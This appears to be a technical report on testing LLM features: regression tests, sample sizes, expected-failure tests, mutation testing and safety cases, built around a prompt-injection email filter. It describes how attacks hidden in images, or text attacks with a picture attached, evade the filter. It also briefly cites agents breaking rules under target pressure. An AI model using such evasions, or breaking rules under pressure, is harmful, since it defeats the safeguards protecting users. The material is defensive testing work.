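*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests that run automatically after any substantial change to the model, prompt templates, document retrieval method or the documents themselves. They check for broken constraints, such as weaker refusals or new leaks of sensitive data, and ignore harmless changes in wording.

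A company that builds on someone else's model should also run the tests on a schedule, because it may not know when the provider changes something. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure, but one failure could also be ordinary variation between runs.

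The developer also has to choose how finely to divide the results. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise a model's average accuracy while making it fail individual questions it used to get right. It found no single signal that predicted which questions. But tracking every question separately would produce constant alarms. *CASPER* (2026) recommends tracking groups of related inputs on which the model should perform about equally well. For the email filter, these might be attacks in Spanish, in quoted text and in attachments. Each group needs enough examples.

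### Expected-failure tests

A stated limitation needs a test that raises an alert when the safeguard starts to work. Programmers already use such tests for known bugs. In pytest, a Python testing tool, a programmer can mark a test they expect to fail as `xfail`. According to pytest's *How to use skip and xfail*, an unexpected pass normally appears in the summary without failing the test run. With `strict=True`, it fails the whole run, so somebody has to deal with it.

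A test for the filter's image limitation could look like this:

```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(
    strict=True,
    raises=AttackMissed,
    reason="F3: does not detect attacks hidden in images",
)
def test_flags_attack_hidden_in_image():
    email = load_email("image_attack_017.eml")
    if not email_filter.flags(email):
        raise AttackMissed
```

The test requires the filter to flag an email whose attached image contains a hidden instruction. As long as the filter misses the attack, the test fails as expected and the release can go ahead. If an update enables the filter to catch the attack, the test unexpectedly passes, which makes the run fail. The engineer then sees the identifier F3 and uses it to find the sentence that may need changing.

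The blog post *How and why I use pytest's xfail* (2021) points out that a test marked `xfail` shows that something fails, but not why. Its example is a test that fails because the programmer typed the wrong variable name, and would keep failing after someone fixed the bug. The `raises` option helps a little. With `raises=AttackMissed`, pytest would report a missing file as an ordinary failure, because it raises a different exception.

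But if the test software removes images before the email reaches the filter, the test will keep failing as expected even after the filter has learned to read images. The developer can guard against this with two ordinary tests, one checking that the filter catches the same instruction in plain text and the other checking that the model can transcribe the text in the image. The test should also check the filter's decision rather than the model's response, since the model might ignore an attack that the filter missed.

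One unexpected pass is weak evidence that a limitation is gone. A filter that can't read images scores an email with an attack in its image much like a harmless email, so it will flag about 1% of such emails by chance. If the developer wrote a separate strict test for each of 100 such emails, an update that shifted the scores would have a 63% chance of causing at least one unexpected pass, even if the filter still couldn't read images.

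A rule based on a count works better. The developer would run all 100 emails inside the test and raise `AttackMissed` unless the filter flagged at least five. A filter that flags 1% of these emails by chance would reach five only about 0.3% of the time, while one that had improved to catch 10% of image attacks would reach it about 98% of the time.

Tests of a model's answers need the same caution. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, varying the random seed and temperature (which controls how varied the answers are). A single response matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts. Taking the majority of three raised the figure to 95%.

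After an alert, the developer should test the filter on new images before changing the card. The filter may have learned to read printed text but not handwriting, in which case the developer should narrow F3 rather than delete it. Once the developer confirms the improvement, removing the `xfail` mark turns the test into an ordinary regression test, which will fail if a later update brings back the weakness.

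### How many trials a test needs

A model that passes every trial may still fail sometimes. If it fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*. After 300 refusals in a row, for example, the upper bound on the compliance rate is about 1%. Drug regulators use the same "rule of three" for side effects that didn't appear in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

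Comparing two versions takes more trials, because both results are uncertain. The number needed for each version is roughly

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size.

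The developer needs about 435 trials per version to detect a fall in refusals from 95% to 90%, and about 2,320 to detect a rise in false alarms from 1% to 2%. The rise in false alarms doubles the number of customers who have a harmless email blocked, but it is harder to distinguish from chance because it is only one percentage point.

Many public test sets are too small for such comparisons. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated the statistical power of eight of them to detect a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had 22.6% power, and the largest set named, with 2,100 prompts, had 59.3%. Reaching 80% would take about 4,670 prompts per model. AdvBench can still be used to set an upper limit on one model's failure rate. By the rule of three, a model with no failures on its 520 prompts probably has a failure rate below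 about 0.6% on prompts of that kind.

These calculations assume independent trials, but repeated trials of the same prompt aren't independent. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model combinations had no failures in three attempts, while several prompts failed all three times. If a developer sends 87 prompts five times each, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, the 435 answers carry only as much information as about 145 independent ones. Adding new prompts is usually a better use of the budget than adding repeats.

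Li and colleagues allowed for this in their test of agents under pressure to meet targets. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3.75%. But the runs were two versions each of 40 scenarios, so the researchers counted 40 trials. They also used a stricter formula, and got an upper bound of 8.8% on the share of similar scenarios that would produce a violation.

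Testing two models on the same inputs can make a comparison more precise, because differences in the difficulty of the inputs partly cancel out. Li and colleagues estimated violation rates of 49–76% for Grok 4.20 and 30–58% for a small Qwen model. These ranges overlap, but when the researchers compared the models scenario by scenario, they found that Grok's rate was 5 to 33 percentage points higher. A developer with a fixed test set gets the same benefit if it has kept the old version's answers.

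### False alarms across many claims

Suppose a system card has fifty testable claims, and the developer tests each at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, each release will produce 2.5 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%. Engineers who investigate two or three false alarms at every release may soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The *Holm correction* keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the tests at or below 5% by making the tests stricter. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 50, the next with 0.05 ÷ 49, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. At the strictest threshold, detecting a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% takes about 950 trials per version, compared with 435 without the correction.

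Another option is to rerun only the failed tests on fresh inputs and raise an alarm if they fail again. False alarms then fall to about one in every eight releases, but a test with 80% power detects a real change twice in a row only 64% of the time. It may make sense to use the stricter rules for blocking a release and the 5% level for flagging a sentence, since needlessly checking a sentence does much less harm than needlessly delaying a release.

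### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) combines several of these ideas in software for testing AI agents. The software runs an agent many times on one task and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate. It then gives one of three verdicts instead of the usual pass or fail. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

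Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. The observed rate is 90%, but the interval starts at about 79%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With the same observed rate after 100 runs, the interval starts at about 83% and the verdict is still inconclusive. After 200 runs it starts just above 85%, and the agent passes. If the verdict is inconclusive, a person reviews the release, while a failure blocks it.

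AgentAssay reports a regression between an old version and a new one if the fall in the success rate is both statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum. The minimum stops trivial changes from blocking a release, but it also makes the test miss more real falls. If the true fall is 10 percentage points, the observed fall will be smaller than 10 about half the time, so a rule with a 10-point minimum will miss about half of such falls even with many runs. This contradicts Bhardwaj's claim that, with enough runs, the rule will detect a fall of exactly the minimum size with the intended power, such as 90%. A developer who wants to catch falls of 10 points should set the minimum well below 10.

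AgentAssay can reduce the number of runs needed with a *sequential test*, which updates the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough. Suppose the developer wants to tell a success rate of 90% from one of 80%. Starting from zero, each failure adds ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1), about 0.69, to a running total, and each success subtracts about 0.12, so one failure cancels roughly six successes. With a 5% limit on false alarms and a 10% limit on missed regressions, the agent fails when the total reaches 2.89 and passes when it reaches −2.25. The test can therefore end after five runs if all of them fail, or after 20 if all of them succeed.

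This test needs an average of about 54 runs if the agent still succeeds 90% of the time, while a fixed-length test needs about 100. Bhardwaj gives an average of 34 if the rate has fallen to 80%, but the paper's formula gives about 54 in that case too.

The experiments used five models on three kinds of task: online shopping, customer support and writing code. They took 7,605 runs and cost $227. Bhardwaj compared several methods on four of the models:

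| Method | Average new runs per check | Saving | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | 78% | 0% |
| Sequential test with behavioural fingerprints | 20.3 | 80% | 86% |
| Full system, using saved records | 0 | 100% | 94% |

These figures don't show how well AgentAssay catches regressions. The success rate stayed at 100%, so the methods that look only at success had nothing to detect, and their power of 0% isn't evidence against them. A *behavioural fingerprint* is a set of 14 numbers describing how the agent worked, such as which tools it used and how long its answers were. The 86% is the share of checks that detected a difference in these numbers. Such a difference may be harmless, and Bhardwaj had not yet finished the experiments that deliberately introduce regressions.

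The 78% saving also comes from an unusually easy case, an agent that never failed. Such an agent always reaches the passing threshold after the same number of runs, so every sequential test stopped at 22. An agent that sometimes fails would usually need more runs. The 100% saving comes from analyzing records of earlier runs. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, a new version has no such records, so checking it for regressions still requires new runs.

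Savings matter more for agents than for the email filter, which can score thousands of stored emails cheaply. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent can cost $5–15 per run, so testing 50 tasks 100 times each would cost $25,000–75,000. The experiments used far simpler tasks, and 100 runs cost 29 cents on average.

### Changing what the system should do

Sometimes a developer wants to change some of a system's rules and keep everything else the same. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, measured how often this works for agents controlled by a written prompt. One AI model read a specification and wrote tests for it. Another model, which saw only some of the tests, edited the agent's prompt until the agent passed all of those. Rehan calls this step *compiling* the specification. Rehan hid the other tests from this second model to check whether the agent had learned the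 rules or only the visible examples.

Rehan tried this with four agents, which handled customer support, data analysis, technical incidents and expense claims. Each had an original specification and a revised one with two or three changes. The revised support agent, for instance, had to flag abuse while still checking customers' identities before changing their accounts. The editing model started from the original agent's prompt and had access only to tests of the revised specification. Rehan then ran hidden tests of the old behaviour that was supposed to stay the same.

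| | Original specification | Revised specification |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that compiled | 11 of 12 (92%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Hidden tests of the current specification passed | 97% | 78% |
| Hidden tests of the old behaviour passed | | 97% |

The last two rows average only the seven attempts that compiled. Those mostly kept the old behaviour, but the five that failed might have lost more of it. Leaving out the failures is reasonable when deciding whether to release a new version, because an agent that fails its visible tests shouldn't be released anyway. Even with an average of 97%, the loss could be serious, because the other 3% might include the identity check.

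The new behaviour was less reliable. All seven agents passed every visible test but only 78% of the hidden ones, and the support agent averaged 62.5% on the hidden tests. A developer who updated a system card using the visible test results would have overstated how well the new rules worked.

Several of the failed attempts came within one or two tests of success. In some, an ambiguous specification had led to conflicting tests, so making one pass caused another to fail, and vice versa. Claims about a safeguard can also conflict. If a new model makes attacks look more like harmless emails, there may be no threshold at which the email filter meets both F1 and F2. The developer would then have to improve the filter or change one of the claims.

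Rehan ran each complete attempt three times but didn't measure how reliably a finished agent passed each test. For real products, Rehan recommends running ordinary tests 10 times with at least 90% success and high-risk tests 50 times with no failures. By the rule of three, 50 successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. The no-failure requirement is also demanding, since an agent that fails 1% of the time would miss it in about 40% of checks.

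### Objections to relying on tests

Hidden tests are the usual defence against fitting a system to its tests, and the gap between 100% and 78% in Rehan's experiment shows why they are needed. Rehan kept the hidden tests in storage that the prompt-writing model couldn't open and prevented it from editing the visible ones. But engineers who see the hidden score at every release and keep whichever version scores best will gradually fit the system to the hidden tests too. Rehan suggests moving failed hidden tests into the visible set during real use, so the developer has to keep writing new hidden tests.

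A change in an automatic judge can look like a change in the safeguard. Li and colleagues compared four judging models in pairs and found that each pair agreed on whether an agent had broken the rules in 86.5–95.1% of cases. Swapping one judge for another could therefore change more verdicts than the five-point fall a developer hopes to detect. Using a fixed snapshot of the judge helps until the provider withdraws it. The developer should then have the new judge grade answers from the new version of the safeguard and saved answers from the old one.

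An unchanged judge sometimes gives different verdicts on identical reruns. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) treats a 5% rate of changed verdicts as typical for Claude and Gemini, and calculates that detecting a further five percentage points takes about 185 items. The judge's errors also make real changes harder to detect. If it mislabels 5% of refusals and 5% of harmful answers, a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% will look like a fall from 90.5% to 86%, and detecting it will take about 800 trials per version instead of 435. The developer can avoid these extra trials where a fixed rule can decide the result, such as whether the filter raised a flag.

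Public test sets can also leak into training data, and a model may then do well on the published prompts without being any safer on others. An expected-failure test could give a false alert for the same reason, if a developer trained the filter on the test's own images. Private or newly written tests reduce the risk. But new tests may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the developer has to run them on the old version too, and should keep past snapshots to do this.

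The hardest problem is that tests give no information about kinds of input they don't include. If the developer adds voice messages to the email assistant, every test in the register could still pass. An automatic check can partly address this by comparing the input types the product accepts with those in the register, and blocking the release if any type has neither a claim nor a limitation. AgentAssay has a similar measure for agents. If the tests use only three of an agent's ten tools, its tool coverage is 30%. But a test that uses a tool may still miss a fault in it.

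Asking a model to write more tests may leave the most important gaps open. Rehan found that the test-writing model avoided hostile and profane messages because of its safety training, even when the specification called for detecting abuse, so people had to supply those examples. Developers can also add a test for each attack that succeeds in real use, but these tests only cover gaps that someone has already found.

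## Mutation testing as a check on the tests

A regression test is useful only if it fails when something breaks. Suppose an engineer writes a test for the email filter's 90% catch rate, but the test mistakenly reads last month's saved results instead of running the filter. The test will pass at every release, whatever happens to the filter. Mutation testing can expose mistakes like this. The engineer breaks a copy of the system on purpose and checks whether any test fails.

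Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing in a class paper in 1971, and researchers developed it later that decade. A programmer makes one small change to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests on the altered copy, or *mutant*. If a test that passed on the original fails on the mutant, the tests have detected (or "killed") the mutant. If every test still passes, the programmer has found a specific fault that the tests would miss.

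The *mutation score* is the share of valid mutants that the tests detect:

mutation score = mutants detected ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An *equivalent mutant* is an altered copy that behaves exactly like the original, so no test could detect it. For instance, changing "greater than 4" to "at least 5" has no effect in a program that handles only whole numbers.

The reworded prompts that Moshood and colleagues used are new tests rather than mutants in this sense, because they alter the user's request and not the system. Altering an agent's standing instructions would create a mutant, since those instructions are part of the system.

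### Mutants of the email filter

The filter's register has tests for three published sentences: F1 (flags 1% of harmless prompts), F2 (catches 90% of the attacks in an English test set) and F3 (does not detect attacks hidden in images). Suppose the card also says "Checks the text of every email, including emails with images", but nobody added that sentence to the register.

The developer makes five altered copies of the filter and runs the three tests on each. No email in the test sets for F1 and F2 contains an image.

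| Change to the copy | F1: harmless emails flagged (passes at 0.7–1.3%) | F2: English attacks caught (passes at 87–93%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter disabled | 0% | 0% | Detected |
| Threshold raised from 2.33 to 2.6 | 0.5% | 84% | Detected |
| Model replaced, so every score falls by 0.5 | 0.2% | 78% | Detected |
| Filter skips any email that contains an image | 1% | 90% | Missed |
| Filter ignores images but still reads the text | 1% | 90% | Equivalent |

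The last copy is equivalent to the original because the filter already couldn't detect attacks in images. The tests detected three of the four remaining valid mutants, so the mutation score is 75%.

The missed mutant is a serious fault, since an attacker could get past it by attaching any picture to an email. It makes the card's fourth sentence false, yet every test passes, so no test checks that sentence. The developer can fix this by adding a set of text attacks with harmless pictures attached to the tests, which would then detect all four valid mutants.

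None of these mutants sets off the test for F3, because that test raises an alert when the filter improves. To check the test, the developer needs a copy of the filter that is better in this one respect, such as one that flags every email with writing in an image. If the test raises no alert for this copy, it is broken.

The score also depends on how large the faults are. Raising the threshold only to 2.4 would give a false-alarm rate of 0.8% and a catch rate of 88%, and both tests would pass. The developer may accept that, since the published figures would still be roughly right.

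### Recognizing equivalent mutants

No general procedure can decide whether a mutant is equivalent, so testers use rules of thumb. Bhardwaj, whose AgentAssay software includes mutation testing, presumes a mutant is equivalent if a set number of trials reveals no statistically significant difference from the original. If the developer of the email filter applied this rule using only the emails in the register, the copy that skips emails with images would count as equivalent and drop out of the calculation, and the score would rise from 75% to 100%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the rule can inflate scores by misclassifying subtle faults.

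Shin (2026) proposes a similar rule for self-driving cars in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. A mutant counts as equivalent if it doesn't change the car's control signals, such as steering or throttle, in any scenario in the test suite. This rule has the same weakness, because the results of the tests being evaluated help determine which undetected mutants don't count against them.

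A separate test designed to trigger the fault avoids the problem. For the copy that skips emails with images, one email with an attack in its text and an image attached would show that the fault is real.

### Mutation testing in TDAD

Rehan used separate tests of this kind in TDAD, where one AI model writes an agent's tests and another writes its prompt. Because the wording of the prompt differs each time, Rehan couldn't plan changes to particular words. Instead, each specification lists *mutation intents*, which are faults that a careless developer might introduce. For example, the customer support agent might act without checking a customer's identity, or the data analysis agent might invent numbers.

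Once an agent has passed its visible tests, a third AI model, which never sees the tests, rewrites the prompt to carry out one of these intents while keeping the prompt plausible. An *activation probe*, a test case aimed at the intended fault, then checks whether the agent's behaviour changed. (It is unrelated to the probes that read a model's activations.) If the behaviour hasn't changed after five attempts, Rehan leaves the mutant out of the score. In the experiments, 87% of the intents took effect.

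Rehan then ran the visible tests on each valid mutant and counted a single failed test as a detection. The results are averages over the attempts that compiled:

| Agent | Mutation score, original specification | Mutation score, revised specification | Hidden tests passed, revised specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Data analysis | 94% | 100% | 88% |
| Technical incidents | 86% | 100% | 80% |
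| Expense claims | 100% | 100% | 82% |

These scores are coarse because each specification had only six or seven intents. The incident agent's 86% means that the tests detected six of seven mutants. In both successful attempts, they missed the mutant that skipped looking up the runbook, the written procedure for handling an incident. That consistency suggests a real gap in the tests. The mutant that invented numbers went undetected in only one of three attempts.

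The 13% of intents that never took effect are harder to interpret. Some may have been unrealistic, or the prompt may have been robust against them. But Rehan warns that leaving them out may overstate the quality of the tests if some reflect blind spots. If all of them did, a score of 100% would drop to about 87%.

### Whether artificial faults stand in for real ones

Tests need to catch real faults as well as planted ones, so mutation testing relies on the *coupling effect*. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) describes this as the tendency of tests that uncover simple errors to uncover much more complex ones too. If it holds, a developer can check tests against simple mutants and expect the tests that catch them to catch complicated bugs as well.

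The evidence from ordinary software is fairly good. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly 15 million mutants that Google had generated over six years. For code changes that had introduced high-priority bugs, it found that mutation testing would have reported a mutant that the existing tests missed and that the tests later written with the bug fix detected. This doesn't prove that a developer who saw the mutant would have written the right test, but the mutant would at least have pointed to the gap.

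Developers at Google also wrote more tests for files in which they had seen more mutants. A comparison group that received only reports of which lines the tests ran showed no such increase. Projects chose whether to use mutation testing, so differences between teams could explain part of the result, although Petrović and colleagues checked and rejected three other explanations.

Not all real faults are coupled to mutants. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) uses a classification of 357 real faults in Java programs. Of these, 262 (73%) were coupled to mutants, meaning that a test able to detect the mutants would also detect the fault. Another 32 would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutation, and 63 (18%) weren't coupled to mutants at all.

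There is less reason to expect coupling in AI systems, because the early theory assumed programs that were nearly right. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) describes the usual aim of testing as finding a limited set of inputs on which correct answers would imply a correct program, as long as the program isn't "pathological". A programmer's mistake often leaves most of a program intact, but retraining a model changes many weights at once, and the result can't be described as a few small edits.

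In Rehan's results, the visible tests for the revised customer support agent detected every valid mutant, yet the agents that passed those tests failed more than a third of the hidden tests. Nobody had planted those failures. Only two attempts at this agent succeeded, and an AI model wrote the hidden tests, so some of them may have been wrong. But across all four agents, the average mutation score rose from 96% under the original specifications to 100% under the revised ones, while the agents passed far fewer hidden tests, so a developer who looked only at the mutation score would have thought the tests were getting better.

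### AgentAssay's mutations and theorem

Bhardwaj defines 12 mutations of AI agents, in four classes:

| Part of the agent | Mutations |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a key word with a synonym; reorder the instructions; add irrelevant text; remove an instruction |
| Tools | Remove a tool; reorder the list of tools; add misleading information to a tool's description |
| Model | Swap in a comparable model; swap in an older or weaker one |
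| Context | Cut the input short; add irrelevant passages; reorder the passages |

Bhardwaj points out that a well-designed agent should behave the same after a synonym replaces a word, but not after an instruction disappears. Tests may therefore miss a synonym mutant because the agent is robust, not because the tests are weak, and adding such mutants can make the overall score harder to interpret. Bhardwaj also recommends a separate score for each class of mutant, which helps.

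The paper includes a theorem that connects the mutation score to the chance of catching a real regression. If the tests have a mutation score of at least τ, and a regression changes the agent's behaviour by at least δ, then

P(the tests detect the regression) ≥ τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

where δ₀ is the average effect of a single mutation. With a mutation score of 0.9, the guaranteed chance is about 57% for a regression as large as an average mutation and 86% for one three times as large. It never exceeds 90%.

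To prove this, Bhardwaj treats a real regression as a series of small mutations. If the tests detect each mutation independently with probability τ, the chance that they miss all of them shrinks as the series gets longer. The argument assumes that the regression can be broken down into mutations from the list, that detections are independent, and that tests which would detect one of the mutations alone will also detect the whole regression.

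The third assumption can fail in an ordinary update. Suppose a new model raises the filter's scores by 0.5 for English emails only, and an engineer raises the threshold by 0.5 to compensate. Either change alone would fail F1 and F2. Together they cancel out on the English test sets, so every test passes. But the catch rate for attacks in other languages falls from 50% to 31%, because the threshold has risen while their scores have stayed the same.

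The theorem also uses a single average score across all kinds of fault. If the tests catch nearly all changes to tools but few missing instructions, the average will greatly overstate their chance of catching an update that drops an instruction.

Nobody can yet use the formula to calculate a real guarantee. Bhardwaj reports no value for δ₀ and no mutation scores, and acknowledges that researchers haven't validated the coupling effect at scale for agent mutations. The theorem is best read as stating what would have to be true for a high score to be reassuring.

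### Faults in the rules around an agent

Much of the protection for an agent's users comes from ordinary software that decides which actions to allow. This software is easier to mutate than a model because a developer can switch off one rule and leave everything else the same.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026, *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*) applied mutation testing in November 2026 to a program that sits between an agent and outside services. They disabled five protections one at a time and ran the same 43 tests on each altered copy. The tests used scripted requests and no language model, so the results don't vary by chance.

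| Protection disabled | Tests that failed, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| Removing information a service shouldn't receive | 2 |
| Checking whether a service is eligible for the request | 15 |
| Blocking actions the agent isn't authorized to take | 4 |
| Stopping when it is unclear whether an action went through | 3 |
| Remembering completed actions, so they don't happen twice | 2 |

The tests detected all five mutants, for a score of 100%. Only two tests detect the mutant that sends private information to outside services. If someone deleted them while tidying up, the program could start doing this and the remaining 41 tests would still pass. Mutating the eligibility check made fifteen tests fail, but that doesn't necessarily mean the check is better protected, because several tests exercise the same mechanism.

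Waghmare and Sufi chose their five mutants by hand, and a different five might have produced a different score. They warn that such a small set "cannot establish mutation adequacy".

They also found a flaw in another part of the program, which checks the evidence that a replacement service behaves like the old one. It accepts the evidence if every test case gives the expected result, so it also accepts evidence with no test cases. A register of claims could have the same flaw. If someone empties the test set for F2 by mistake, a rule that checks only for failures will not detect the problem.

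In a larger study, *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) found many more gaps. They generated 1,084 mutants of ten systems in which several agents divide up the work. In an airline system, for example, one agent directs requests, another answers common questions and a third changes seats. One mutation breaks the handoff between two agents, and another removes the rule that forbids the question-answering agent from changing seats.

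Kahani and Bagherzadeh compared three ordinary test suites: quick checks like those developers write, randomly chosen tests, and tests of whether the system completes its tasks. The quick checks did best, scoring 0.717 when any change in how the agents worked together counted as a detection, but only 0.559 when the test had to reveal a forbidden tool call. A fourth suite, which tested every agent, tool, handoff and restriction, scored 1.000 on both measures. This was almost guaranteed because most of the mutations alter those same elements.

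The ordinary suites were worst at detecting a removed restriction, with scores of 0.19 to 0.28. It is unclear how worrying this is, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh describe the removal in their introduction as giving the question-answering agent a forbidden booking action, but state in their method section that the agent still can't call the tool. If it can't, many of these mutants may be nearly equivalent to the original system. The scores may also be low simply because people who test whether a system completes its tasks rarely ask it to do something it should refuse.

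### Detections that happen by chance

The email filter gives the same email almost exactly the same score every time, so a failed test is a clear detection of the mutation. A test of an agent may fail by chance, because the agent's results vary between runs.

Rehan counts one failed test as a detection, so chance failures can inflate the detection rate. The support agent typically had 47 visible tests. If an unaltered agent failed each test 1% of the time, independently, it would fail at least one in about 38% of complete runs. The tests would then seem to detect a mutant about 38% of the time even if none of them covered its fault. Rehan reports no reruns of the unaltered agents that would show how often this happened.

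Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times on both the original and the mutant and took a majority vote. This removes many chance detections, but a large test suite is still more likely to produce one than a small suite, so some of its advantage may be luck. Comparing the original with itself, using the same tests and number of runs, would show how much of the advantage is luck.

AgentAssay uses statistical tests for the comparison, but it defines detection very broadly. A mutant counts as detected if the verdict changes, if the success rate differs significantly and by at least a minimum amount, or if the distribution of outputs shifts, for example because the agent takes more steps. A new model will often change the number of steps without making any published claim false. A developer checking documentation should therefore count a detection only when the test for the affected claim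 fails. Shin makes a similar distinction for self-driving cars. A mutant is *weakly killed* if it changes how the car steers or accelerates, and *strongly killed* only if it makes the car break a safety rule that the car would otherwise have followed.

### Cost

Mutation testing repeats the tests for each mutant. This is practical for the email filter, because five mutants and 7,500 stored emails require only 37,500 scores. For a complex agent, Bhardwaj estimates that one full round of tests costs $25,000–75,000, so testing ten mutants would cost $250,000–750,000.

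Bhardwaj suggests using only the most effective 30% of mutations and stopping each comparison as soon as the result is clear. If early stopping halves the number of runs, the two measures together cut total runs by 85%. But 70 of those 85 percentage points come from leaving mutations out, so the developer doesn't learn how sensitive the tests are to the omitted faults.

Rehan's process was much cheaper, typically costing $2–3 per version of a specification, including writing the tests and the prompt. This was partly because Rehan didn't repeat each test enough times to separate faults from chance.

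Google limits the work by mutating only code that a developer has just changed, and only lines that existing tests run. It makes one mutant per line, since Petrović and colleagues found that the tests usually detect either all the mutants on a line or none. The email filter has similar duplicates. Switching to a model that lowers every score by 0.5 has exactly the same effect on the tests as raising the threshold by 0.5, so a developer who can't run every mutant could skip one of them.

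Google's developers see at most seven undetected mutants per file, and they can mark a mutant as not useful. They don't work from an overall score, which Petrović and colleagues consider hard to act on. Similarly, an engineer can't tell what to fix from a 75% score on the filter's tests, but can from a report that the tests miss a version of the filter that skips emails with images.

### Who should choose the mutants

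The people who wrote the tests are poorly placed to choose the faults, because they will tend to think of the ones they already test for. They may also choose faults that are too easy to detect. Disabling the filter entirely is a good way to check whether the test software is broken, but almost any working test will detect it. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of cloud software, similarly distinguishes between a change that stops a service from starting and a small defect that lets it keep running while errors spread.

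The published claims are a good place to start. For each sentence on the card, someone other than the test's author could create at least one mutant that makes the sentence false. This would have exposed the missing test for emails with images.

Past incidents can supply other mutants. The Claude Code bug that cleared the model's reasoning on every turn appeared only in resumed sessions. A mutant that reproduces it would show whether the current tests cover those sessions.

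Shin recommends starting from a hazard analysis, in which engineers decide what the system must never do and work backwards to possible causes. For a self-driving car, one cause might be that the planning software receives no data about the vehicle in front, so the mutant deletes that vehicle from the message sent to the software for a second or so. For the email assistant, the developer might start from "never forward mail because of a hidden instruction" and arrive at a filter that times out and lets the email through, or one that reads only the first page. Shin's paper proposes this method but doesn't test it. Still, the method could reveal faults that no published claim covers.

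An AI model can also write the mutants. Rehan hid the tests from the model so that it couldn't aim for gaps or avoid them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) compares that approach with showing the model the tests, and looks for faulty programs that pass the existing tests but fail a larger set. Showing the model the tests makes sense when the aim is to find gaps, but if the model looks for faults the tests miss, a low score is not a fair estimate of how many ordinary faults the tests would miss.

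Whoever chooses the mutants can also distort the score by including many of one kind. If the filter's developer added 20 more copies with much higher thresholds, the tests would detect all of them. The score would rise from 75% to 96%, with no new tests and the same gap for emails with images. *MILE* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2024) addresses this with a score based on how many different groups of mutants each test input detects. Reporting the detected and missed mutants for each kind of fault would also work and would be easier for readers to understand.

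### High scores and missing limitations

A high mutation score shows that the tests are sensitive to the faults someone listed, but not that the card lists every important limitation. If the email assistant gains support for voice messages that the filter can't examine, no mutant will reveal the gap, because each mutant breaks an existing check and there is none for voice messages.

The claim itself can also be wrong despite a good score. If the English test set contains only old, easy attacks, F2 may respond reliably to every change in the filter even though 90% is far too high for the attacks customers now receive.

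The list of mutants needs updating along with the system. The copy that ignores images was equivalent only because the original filter couldn't read them. Once the developer adds image reading to the filter and removes the warning from the card, ignoring images becomes a serious fault. If the developer keeps excluding that mutant because of the old analysis, the score could stay at 100% even if no test checks the new claim about images.

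## Safety cases that are updated as the system changes

When a regression test shows that the email filter catches fewer attacks than its card claims, the developer has to correct the card and decide whether the email assistant is still safe enough to use. To decide that, the developer needs to know why the published rate was good enough. This reason is recorded in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting, but not in the register of tests. Companies in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and rail have used safety cases for years.

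### Parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The *objective* defines "safe enough", for example as a maximum rate of harm. The *argument* breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The *evidence* consists of observable facts, such as test results, that support those claims. The *scope* lists the conditions under which the argument holds, including the version of the system and the safeguards in place. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

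A *defeater* is a fact, condition or event that would weaken or invalidate a claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is "Unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". If nobody can rule that out, the claim needs better evidence or a narrower scope.

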